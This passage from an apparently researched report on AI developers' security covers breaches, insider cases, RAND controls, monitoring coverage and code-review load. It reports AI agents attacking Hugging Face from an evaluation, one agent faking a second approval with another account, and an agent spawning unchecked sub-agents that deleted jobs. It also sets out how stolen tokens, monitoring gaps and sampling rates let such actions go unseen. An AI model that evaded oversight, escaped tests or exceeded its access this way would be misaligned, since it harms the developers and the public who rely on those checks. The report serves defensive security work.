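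The two descriptions may differ mainly in what counts as "critical". A method that saves 5% of the cost of training might seem routine to OpenAI and very attractive to a competitor. A director could avoid that argument by picking ten recent methods and asking how many people can read each one.

### What one stolen account can reach

In July 2026 three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron tested OpenAI's defences from outside. They started with its public discussion forum, which runs on Discourse software. A flaw in how the forum processed images let them run their own code on its server, where they found login tokens, the strings of characters that keep a user signed in. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's GitHub account, so the researchers could ask the agent to open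 the monorepo. The test took less than 72 hours and ended when they proposed a harmless change to one file as proof of access.

The forum was not an important system, and an executive reviewing the company's most valuable assets would have had little reason to ask about it. But the intruders gained access to whatever the employee and the employee's agent could reach. Hacktron wrote in a blog post quoted by Plumb that the connected services could in theory have included Slack and email as well.

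Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) put the cost of the AI models used in the attack at under $3,000, well within the $10,000 budget that RAND assigns to its second-weakest class of attacker. The researchers had a version of Claude that Anthropic reserves for qualified security professionals, but according to the security firm ThreatDown, criminals can buy illicit access to such accounts for as little as $800.

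OpenAI thanked the researchers, fixed its part of the problem within about 14 hours of their report, and reduced what the forum's tokens could access. Mint reported that OpenAI's own review found only "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes. That fits Hacktron's account that it stopped early, so the incident is better evidence of what an attacker could have taken than of any actual loss. Hacktron gains customers from a story like this, and it may also have reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since a notice above Jaiswal's *Breaking into PostHog* on Hacktron's website announces a partnership between the two companies.

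Anthropic had a comparable experience that autumn. Cathedral Systems, a start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, spent several days attacking Anthropic's software directly without success, then pointed AI agents at the business programs Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral said that within 12 hours the agents had found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed the company's most advanced models. The Washington Post obtained Cathedral's report in October.

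Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including ones that held business contacts and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of failing to disclose everything it had done, although Anthropic's testing programme requires full disclosure. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

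Both companies have commercial interests at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, while Cathedral sells cyber defence to the US government and benefits from alarming reports. Their accounts conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's denials cover code, weights and customers' conversations. Cathedral's most worrying claim concerns staff discussions on Slack, and Anthropic's published statements neither confirm nor deny it. For research secrets, those discussions matter most, because a channel where engineers argue about why a training run failed could be more useful to a rival than the sales records.

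Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He thought Cathedral had found something serious and, according to Inc. Russia, saw a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software suppliers. He does not work for Cathedral or Anthropic, so his opinion probably deserves more weight than theirs.

A smaller theft at OpenAI suggests that narrower access limits the damage from a breach. Attackers planted malicious versions of TanStack, a widely used code library, and stole credentials from two employees' devices. They reached a limited subset of OpenAI's internal repositories, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Confirms TanStack NPM Supply Chain Attack*. Devices at any company might be compromised in much the same way, but here the damage was presumably limited to what those two employees had permission to access.

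### Linwei Ding at Google

An insider can steal information without breaking in. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China.

The federal indictment of March 2024 describes how Ding took the documents. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres, so he had good reason to read many of them. From May 2022 he copied their contents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, a method that helped him avoid immediate detection. Later, while he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the door of a Google building, which made it look as though he was at work in the United States.

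Google first noticed him uploading files in December 2023, when he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month Google learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It searched his earlier activity only after that, and found uploads going back 19 months.

Access permissions could not have prevented much of this, because Ding needed a lot of what he read for his job. Monitoring did eventually work, but after the first alarm Ding gave a plausible explanation and signed a statement. Google changed its mind because of information from outside its computer systems. It would have found the rest sooner if it had searched his full history after the first alarm.

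### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The second case is still an allegation. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI hired in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations at the company's San Francisco offices.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, but prosecutors identified it as a small hobbyist circuit board that sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*. The company used its own AI models to work out where the device came from, put a camera in the room and, prosecutors say, filmed Alfozan, an employee, looking behind the television. Staff also opened an unattended bag and found his wallet beside a second recorder, according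 to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

If the prosecutors are right, the physical controls around the room were weak. Only executives and their assistants could book it, but that rule did not physically keep anyone else out, and the room had no camera. Other cameras recorded Alfozan near it almost a dozen times in September, although he had no business there. Evidently nobody was looking for that pattern until the device turned up.

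Prosecutors also say he repeatedly asked Codex, a tool that OpenAI gave its staff, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and sought related context such as Slack messages, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relayed a Financial Times article. RAND had warned in its report that internal AI tools might show people information they have no authority to see. Even a tool that shows employees only what they are permitted to see makes unnecessary access more dangerous, because they no longer have to know where to look.

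The same article attributes the discovery to a routine check, which deserves some credit. The recorder had been in place for about two days, but prosecutors say they have found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September. If both are true, someone had been recording there for weeks before the check caught him.

The prosecution's case has become stronger and narrower since October. Officials first presented it as a national security matter, but the indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan only with intercepting conversations, not with economic espionage or stealing trade secrets (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). In November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They also said they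 had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices and found trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements are compatible because possessing such material does not prove why he had it or whether he gave it to anyone.

On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The trial should begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions and deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government. The maximum sentence is five years, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

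OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. It made that statement before prosecutors described what was on his computer. The statement also does not cover executives' conversations in a conference room, which controls on weights would not have protected.

### What an insider-risk programme does

An insider-risk programme is meant to make such harm less likely and to detect it sooner. It usually begins with vetting, which means checking a candidate's identity, work history and outside interests. Vetting catches some liars, but it can't detect later changes in a person's loyalties, debts or grievances. It would probably not have stopped either man. Ding had been at Google for about three years before his first known upload, and Alfozan had degrees from MIT and Berkeley and had worked at Meta for five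 years.

Access reviews are meant to keep permissions from accumulating. Every few months, managers check what their staff can reach and cancel what they no longer need. But a busy manager with 200 permissions to check may approve them all. It is safer to let permissions expire unless someone renews them, because access then ends if nobody acts. RAND's ISL3 includes a strict version for powerful accounts, which receive extra permissions only for the duration of a task. These controls have to cover coding agents too. In Plumb's article, Erik Avakian, a former CISO for the state of Pennsylvania, advised security chiefs to start with the credential an agent uses and find out everything it can read, write and connect to.

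Monitoring looks for misuse of access that staff legitimately have. Software models each person's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as a large upload to a personal account or a search through another team's files at night. Because very few employees steal, even a very good system will flag mostly honest people. If five people at a company of 5,000 are stealing, a system that catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else will flag four or five thieves and about 50 honest employees. More than nine in ten of those flagged will have done nothing wrong, and an investigator who forgets this will treat many innocent colleagues as suspects.

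The programme should also support staff, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like a security measure. An employee who has gambling debts, or who has started taking money from a stranger for "consulting", is more likely to ask for help if doing so won't end her career. Someone who has clicked on a bad link should be able to report it without shame. A developer that monitors staff without supporting them may learn of their problems only after a security incident. RAND recommends whistleblower protection at levels as low as ISL2, along with exit procedures that close departing employees' accounts.

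### Lost trust and suspicion by nationality

An insider-risk programme that staff distrust can make a company less safe, because colleagues are often the first to notice that something is wrong and will keep quiet if they expect an unfair investigation. During the leak inquiry described earlier, OpenAI's security staff asked several employees to unlock their personal phones. The company may have had good grounds, but researchers who heard about it will probably be more reluctant to contact the security team about anything. The stricter measures at ISL4, which include reporting personal relationships and having social media posts reviewed, would strain trust further. A company can reduce the damage by publishing what it monitors, limiting who sees the results, and letting an accused employee respond before it decides.

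AI developers have reason to worry about foreign governments, which recruit their own citizens abroad and sometimes threaten their families. That makes suspicion by nationality a particular danger, because nationality is a poor guide to individuals. AI developers hire many researchers from other countries, including China, and almost all of them are honest. If one in 1,000 employees from some country were a thief, compared with one in 5,000 among everyone else, a rule that treated every employee from that country as a suspect would still be wrong 999 times in 1,000. It would also overlook an American with debts, whom a foreign service can bribe as easily as anyone.

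The Ding and Alfozan cases cannot supply real rates, because two cases that reached court do not show how many insiders escaped notice or where they came from. Alfozan was the only Saudi employee at OpenAI, according to Antena 3, and the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, described the case as an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national". Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, urged people not to draw conclusions from his nationality. The evidence about what Alfozan did, which includes the recordings, the visits to a room he had no reason to enter and the second device, would be just as incriminating if he had a different nationality.

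The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in February 2022 after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. An AI developer that cast the same suspicion on its staff would also find it harder to recruit, and the researchers it offended could take what they know to a competitor. It can avoid much of the problem by basing checks on what a job gives access to, so that everyone who can read the most valuable secrets, including executives, goes through the same vetting and monitoring.

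## What technical controls do, and where they depend on people

Careful hiring and monitoring make employee theft less likely, but honest employees still lose passwords, copy files to the wrong place and believe convincing phone calls. Technical controls can stop many of these mistakes from leading to theft. People decide where each control applies and who may bypass it, so a developer can buy very good controls and still leave some of its most valuable work outside them.

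RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights emphasised six safeguards: keeping fewer copies of the weights, authorising fewer people to use them, hardening the interfaces staff use to access a model, hiring outsiders to test the company's security by attacking it, building independent layers of defence, and using confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is processing them. It also recommended approval by two people and limits on outgoing data.

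### Fewer copies and fewer people

If a developer keeps one copy of its weights on a well-secured server and another on a researcher's test server, a thief will target the test server. From SL2 upward, RAND recommends that developers keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and track every copy on their networks. Other safeguards depend on this tracking, because a company cannot protect a copy it doesn't know about. SL3 adds machines reserved for weights and the data that protects them.

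Staff who undo a technical control usually have good reasons. For example, an engineer might copy model weights to a spare machine to diagnose a fault, then forget to delete the copy once the fault is fixed. If her team leader can approve the copy, the person judging the risk also wants the fault fixed. It is safer for the security team to decide on the request and for the copy to be deleted automatically on a set date unless someone renews it.

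Giving fewer people access to model weights leaves a foreign intelligence service with fewer employees to bribe or threaten, and a hacker with fewer accounts worth stealing. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to cut access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought a cut that deep unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

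In August 2026 Anthropic said it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot compare the total with the low tens. Automated accounts are easy to overlook, since the engineer who writes a program may not think of it as granting access to anyone. If 20 people are allowed to read the weights but 500 researchers can run a program that reads them, the number of people with access may be closer to 500.

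### Interfaces that keep the weights inside

Most people who work with a model don't need its weights. A researcher testing a model's arithmetic only has to send it questions and read the answers. A hardened interface lets her do this through a small program that accepts a few simple kinds of request and includes as little outside code as possible. RAND calls for hardened interfaces at SL3 and for specialised hardware on external interfaces at SL4. A malicious employee, or a hacker using an employee's account, can then use the model but would struggle to copy it. RAND thinks good interfaces could also ease the dispute over how many people should have access, since a company can let many people use a model if few of them can copy it.

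Some research requires more than asking a model questions and reading its answers. A scientist studying how a model works has to see the intermediate values it calculates, and someone adapting it has to change the weights. Every function added for them gives a thief something else to try. These exceptions are hard to spot because they look like ordinary feature requests, so an engineer might add an export button for a colleague without realising that this is a security decision. Requiring a security review for any change to the interface would at least put the decision before someone who understands its security implications.

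### Approval by two people

Two-person approval requires a colleague to agree before an employee can do something sensitive with the weights, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice and a hacker needs a second account. RAND includes this control at SL3. Anthropic lists it among ten controls on its weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarises a document from the company. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell whether its two-person approval has exceptions.

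Two-person approval works only if the second person looks at the request. If an approver receives 40 requests a day and clicks "yes" on each within seconds, an executive who reads the log will see two names on every action and perfect compliance, even though only one person considered each request.

Software can also count two accounts as two people when one person or AI agent controls both. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave AI agents access to the live internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how one agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project, then used another account it controlled to make the change look approved. A developer whose staff and coding agents share accounts could have the same problem, so each approval should require a physical key held by a different person.

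Emergencies create the most awkward exceptions. If a model goes down at night while the second approver is asleep, most companies will want one engineer to be able to act alone, but whoever holds that emergency access can defeat the control. RAND's SL5 instead rules out any back-up method of recovering keys, and suggests barring staff from connecting an outside device to an isolated network even to fix a critical fault. Customers would notice the resulting outage, so the chief executive has to accept the rule in advance. At lower security levels, a company could allow emergency access but alert the CISO whenever someone uses it and have her ask about it the next morning.

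### Limits on outgoing data

Large model weights are easier to protect because they take longer to copy. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but would need about 230 days if outbound traffic were limited to 100 kilobytes a second. A server writing 10,000 English words a second sends only about 60 kilobytes a second, so it could still answer customers all day within that limit.

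RAND's experts argued heatedly about this limit on outbound data. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, and others thought it ineffective and very harmful. Both groups could be right about different machines. The limit suits a server that only writes text, but would cripple a research cluster that has to move whole models between data centres. A thief who controls 100 of the text servers could also take a piece of the model from each and finish in a little over two days. Even with one server, the limit only delays the theft, and the thief still gets the model if nobody looks at the traffic for eight months.

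At Security Level 4 (SL4), RAND recommends using hardware to limit outgoing bandwidth, because an intruder who has taken over a server might turn off a limit set in software. Anthropic's ten controls include such caps, and Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, research clusters may send data only to approved destinations, and separate controls monitor for unusual volumes. High-risk workloads get no internet access, even indirectly through another system, and instead use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Other research workloads can use the same service to fetch live pages, but only case by case.

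OpenAI's plan does not name the person who decides those cases. The job will be difficult because requests will arrive one at a time, each from a researcher with a good reason for needing a particular website. After a year, the list of approved destinations may be long enough to give a thief many places to send stolen data. Limits of this kind also do very little to protect research secrets, since a few lines of code can get through almost any gap.

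### Confidential computing

A chip has to decrypt a model's weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a heavily protected part of the machine, according to SecurityWeek. To get the decryption key, the chip sends the company's key server a signed statement of which program is running. The server releases the key only if that program is on an approved list. An intruder with full control of the operating system, or a dishonest administrator at a cloud provider, should then be unable to read the weights from memory.

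RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts on only two points, this one and the importance of modern, well-built security foundations. In mid-2024 RAND judged that confidential computing was feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. Another weakness, described earlier, is that makers of commercial AI chips do not claim their chips resist physical attack.

Confidential computing requires a lot of trust in whoever maintains the list of approved programs. If an engineer adds a debugging tool that prints the contents of memory, the chip will correctly report that it is running an approved program, and the key server will release the key. Any addition to the list should need approval from two people who don't need the program themselves.

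### Attacks by invitation

A developer can also pay skilled outsiders to attack it and report how far they got. This can reveal which routes to the weights the other safeguards have left open, though it doesn't block any of them. RAND's recommendations for such testing start at SL2, with compulsory outside reviews and rewards for strangers who report flaws. At SL3, the company tests the physical security of its buildings and hires a well-paid, elite team, which sees the designs and code and plays the part of a dishonest insider. SL4 adds manual and automated attempts to steal the weights, and calls for experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

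Managers can weaken a security test by narrowing its scope. Hacktron got into OpenAI through a discussion forum, and Cathedral got into Anthropic through business software from other companies. An executive commissioning a test of how well a company protects its model weights could easily have left out both the forum and the business software.

Managers also decide what to do about the weaknesses that testing finds. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. There may be good reasons to leave the others unfixed, but somebody has to accept the risk, and a board can ask who accepted it and for how long.

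An annual test also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from human error, or from several unrelated changes that are harmless alone but create a vulnerability together. It is building tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly. Anthropic asks that, before a cybersecurity evaluation begins, outside partners have the model try to break out of the test environment while offline and closely supervised.

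### Training or better controls

People who argue for more staff training often cite a yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, the US telecoms company. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and finds a "human element" in 62% of them, up from 60% a year earlier. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), so they predate the AI models most capable of hacking.

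The term is broader than it sounds. Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* (2024) explains that in the 2024 edition it covered mistakes by insiders and people who fell for a deception, but not malicious acts. DomainTools, a security company, reproduces the components from the 2025 edition: abuse of login details (32%), social tricks such as phishing (23%), errors (14%) and contact with malicious software (7%), with some overlap. If the 2026 figure has similar components, it includes many cases in which a thief used a stolen password, so training is not necessarily the best remedy for the breaches it counts.

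Some technical causes also depend heavily on people. Software flaws were the most common way in, accounting for 31% of breaches. But organisations fully fixed only 26% of the most critical known flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon also found that the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. A breach through an unfixed server appears in the statistics as a software problem, even if the server stayed unfixed because a manager gave the engineers other work. A board therefore cannot use the 62% figure to decide how to divide its money between training and technology.

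Forrester's *Breaking Down Human-Element Breaches To Improve Cybersecurity* argues that training is not enough without technical controls. That is the opinion of a firm that sells security advice, but simple arithmetic supports it for phishing. If a fake login page reaches 100 employees and each has a 10% chance of falling for it, the attacker is almost certain to get at least one password. Even if training halved that chance to 5%, which would be a very good result, the attacker would still succeed more than 99% of the time, because one password is enough.

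A hardware security key protects against fake login pages even when the employee is tired, careless or completely fooled. The key is a small device that proves the employee's identity with a calculation tied to the genuine site's web address, so a fake page at a different address receives nothing that works on the real site. RAND asks for such keys at SL2 for sensitive interactions with weights, and they are among Anthropic's ten controls.

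The keys don't stop an employee from installing malicious software. They also don't protect the token that keeps her signed in after she has used the key, which is the kind of token Hacktron found on OpenAI's forum. Anthropic requires its most powerful cloud accounts to re-authenticate every hour, which should make a stolen token less useful. A thief can also get around the key by telephoning the help desk, claiming to be an employee who has lost hers, and persuading a sympathetic member of staff to provide another way in.

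Verizon calls this sort of invented story pretexting and found it in 6% of breaches, compared with 16% for phishing. In simulated attacks, the median success rate was 40% higher by voice or text message than by email, although the published chart includes only 35 of these campaigns. Help-desk staff need practice at refusing plausible strangers, and a rule that protects them if they annoy a real vice-president by refusing.

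Training is more promising when the company needs only one person to do the right thing than when it needs everyone to. If each of the 100 employees has just a 5% chance of reporting the fake page, the chance that the security team will hear about it is over 99%. With this many employees, the company can't hope to prevent every click, but it can quite easily get a warning, provided staff know whom to tell and don't expect a reprimand.

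RAND calls for regular training from SL2, and at SL3 it also calls for code to enforce security rules wherever possible, so that compliance depends less on people remembering them. Enforcement works best when the rules leave people a reasonable way to do their jobs. Verizon found that 67% of users who accessed AI services from company devices used non-company accounts, and that source code was the most common type of material sent to outside AI models. If a company blocks these services without offering a good alternative, staff may work around the block, for example by photographing their screens.

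### What exemptions do to layers

RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that any one may fail. If a company has three independent layers and each stops 90% of attempts, only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get through all three.

Now the company exempts 5% of its workloads from two of the layers, perhaps because they slow down an important experiment. Against those workloads, 10% of attempts succeed. If attackers spread their attempts evenly across all workloads, the average success rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%, which is six times the earlier rate but still seems low. However, an attacker who targets only the exempt workloads has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

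The table compares some ways to improve matters.

| Arrangement | Success rate if attempts are spread evenly | Success rate against the weakest workloads |
|---|---|---|
| No exemptions | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% of workloads exempt from two layers | 0.6% | 10% |
| 1% of workloads exempt from two layers | 0.2% | 10% |
| 5% exempt from two layers, but every layer stops 95% | 0.26% | 5% |
| 5% exempt from only one layer | 0.15% | 1% |

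Cutting the number of exemptions greatly improves the average but does nothing against an attacker who can find the remaining ones. Restoring one of the two missing layers helps much more. A manager who has to grant an exemption should therefore find out which layers would interfere with the experiment and switch off only those.

The layers also have to be independent. If one setting can turn off all three and somebody leaves them off 1% of the time, the average success rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, even without any official exemptions. That is worse than the 5% exemption, and the company may not know the layers are off.

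### Coverage at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. This was partly sensible, because the evaluation measured how well models could hack, and a filter that blocks hacking would have blocked the test.

That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads a model's notes and alerts an engineer, which does not affect the test score. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its leading training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Although this claim has been tested only on that incident, it suggests that the company already had most of the technology it needed.

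OpenAI also tested some of its other customer safeguards afterwards, in experiments it describes as preliminary. The standard instructions and software that surround its models in customer products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Instructions to stay within bounds might make a model look less capable than it is, which would defeat the purpose of a test meant to find its limits. OpenAI could have run such a test without the instructions but with the reviewing model.

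The main remaining barrier was the isolated test environment. OpenAI had tested it, but the agents found unknown flaws. Layered controls exist for such failures, but the evaluations were exempt from several of them. It is unclear from OpenAI's accounts who, if anyone, consciously decided to run the evaluations without monitors. This may have happened by default, because the monitoring programme had developed around coding rather than research.

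OpenAI's new monitoring rule, described earlier, goes further by covering all tool use by models in the class of Astra, the company's most capable model. Under the rule, individual research teams, who have the most to gain from an exemption, no longer decide whether to monitor.

### Coverage at Anthropic

Anthropic made a similar admission about the incidents in its own evaluations. It wrote in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It has since added real-time monitoring and clearer instructions to the model about what is off limits. When it reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found that staff had made several mistakes in setting up the isolation, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

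Anthropic's longest known gap was in a different safeguard, the filters that should stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside suppliers had vetted these contractors, but many of those suppliers could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated threat.

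A setting meant only for internal use, the shared switch in the calculation above, had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Staff checking the records would have seen no alarms and could have concluded that contractors were behaving well.

Anthropic later had Claude search the conversations for harmful biological content. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the others from tests of the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with content that might have both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. The result is reassuring, but it depends heavily on one of the company's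 own models having flagged the right transcripts.

The gap lasted so long partly because Anthropic had overlooked the platforms when assessing its own risks, including in its February 2026 risk report. A committee that reviewed every exemption would not have found the gap, because nobody had asked for an exemption. The company could have found it by listing every way to reach a model and checking which safeguards ran on each. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The disclosure is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's coverage is worse than its rivals'.

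Partial coverage can also be deliberate. Anthropic monitors its internal use of AI after the fact, and checking all of it would be expensive. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the proportions that the company checks.

| Internal AI traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Extended reasoning by common agent programs | All |
| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Tool use with significant effects, by common coding agents | 25% |
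| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to the same blog post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models all took place in the traffic that it checked at a rate of 0.2%. If the company picked actions at random at that rate, an agent that took 100 separate suspicious actions would have about an 18% chance of having at least one checked. At 5%, the chance would be over 99%. Whoever set the rates was therefore also deciding how much misbehaviour the company was prepared to miss, and a director could understand that choice without knowing how the monitors work.

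Sampling more traffic doesn't help with traffic that never reaches the monitors. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that could act without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents from the deletion. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

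Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. At the end of August, it said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. For the use that is still unmonitored, its directors would need a list showing which teams are involved, who approved each exemption and when it ends.

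## How fast development and release affect oversight

An AI developer can usually produce new models, internal tools and code changes faster than it can hire and train people to check them. Someone other than the maker needs to check each one, and a list of unmonitored systems is useful only if somebody has time to work through it.

### A simple queue

Suppose a security team can finish 50 reviews a week. Requests arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from a request to a decision, in weeks, is

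delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Requests per week | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 week, or half a working day |
| 48 | 0.5 week, or two and a half working days |
| 49 | 1 week |
| 84 | No stable figure, because the backlog grows by 34 a week |

Going from 40 requests to 48 is 20% more work, but it makes the average wait five times as long. An executive who looks at the number of completed reviews will see a busy and productive team, but the researchers who are waiting will notice the delay, and some will start asking for exemptions.

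With 84 requests a week, the team never catches up. After ten weeks, 340 requests are waiting, nearly seven weeks' work even if no more arrive. Managers then have to add reviewers, review less or slow the work down. To restore the half-day wait by hiring, they would need a team that can handle 94 reviews a week, almost twice the original capacity. Reviewing less could mean spending under 60% as long on each request, or checking some requests and letting the others through unchecked. If managers don't choose, the reviewers will probably skim, and the records will still show a completed review for every request.

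If the team checks 40 of the 84 changes at random, a dangerous change is more likely than not to go unchecked. Checking the riskiest 40 works better if someone can recognise them from a short description.

### How AI-written code adds to the load

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

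The best measurements of this problem come from an ordinary mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product.

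| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Total pull requests | | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | | 1.5 times as many |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

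The company increased its number of reviewers by only half, so each had about twice the load. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment. Silent approvals roughly doubled, while the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

The number of pull requests with no human review grew faster than their share of the total. For every 100 pull requests before the target, 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase.

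Much of the checking moved to AI, which adds reviewers. As with layers of defence, an AI reviewer helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the human reviewer or the AI that wrote the code. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff now have no choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read another's work. Two copies of the same model are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes.

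### What flat revert rates leave out

A study by He and colleagues found little change in the share of pull requests that engineers merged, which fell from 91% to 85%. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-written change. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that interpretation seems right.

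It is much weaker evidence about security, because engineers revert a change when they notice a problem, and many security flaws cause no visible trouble. Suppose a change accidentally removes the check that stops one customer from opening another's files. Customers can still log in and work normally, so nobody complains or reverts the change, and the flaw stays until an engineer or an attacker looks for it.

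The number of flaws can also grow while the rate per change stays flat. If one change in 1,000 introduces a serious flaw, a company that increases its monthly changes from 1,000 to 3,100 will introduce about three serious flaws a month instead of one. He and colleagues did not count security flaws, and they warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. The firm also paid for unlimited AI tools, which makes it unusual among software companies but perhaps more like an AI developer.

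Some open-source projects have even less human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, in the open-source projects it studied, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Contributors with little responsibility for a project's code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did. AI developers use a lot of open-source software, so unreviewed changes to it can reach their systems, as the malicious versions of TanStack did at OpenAI.

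### Whether anyone understands the result

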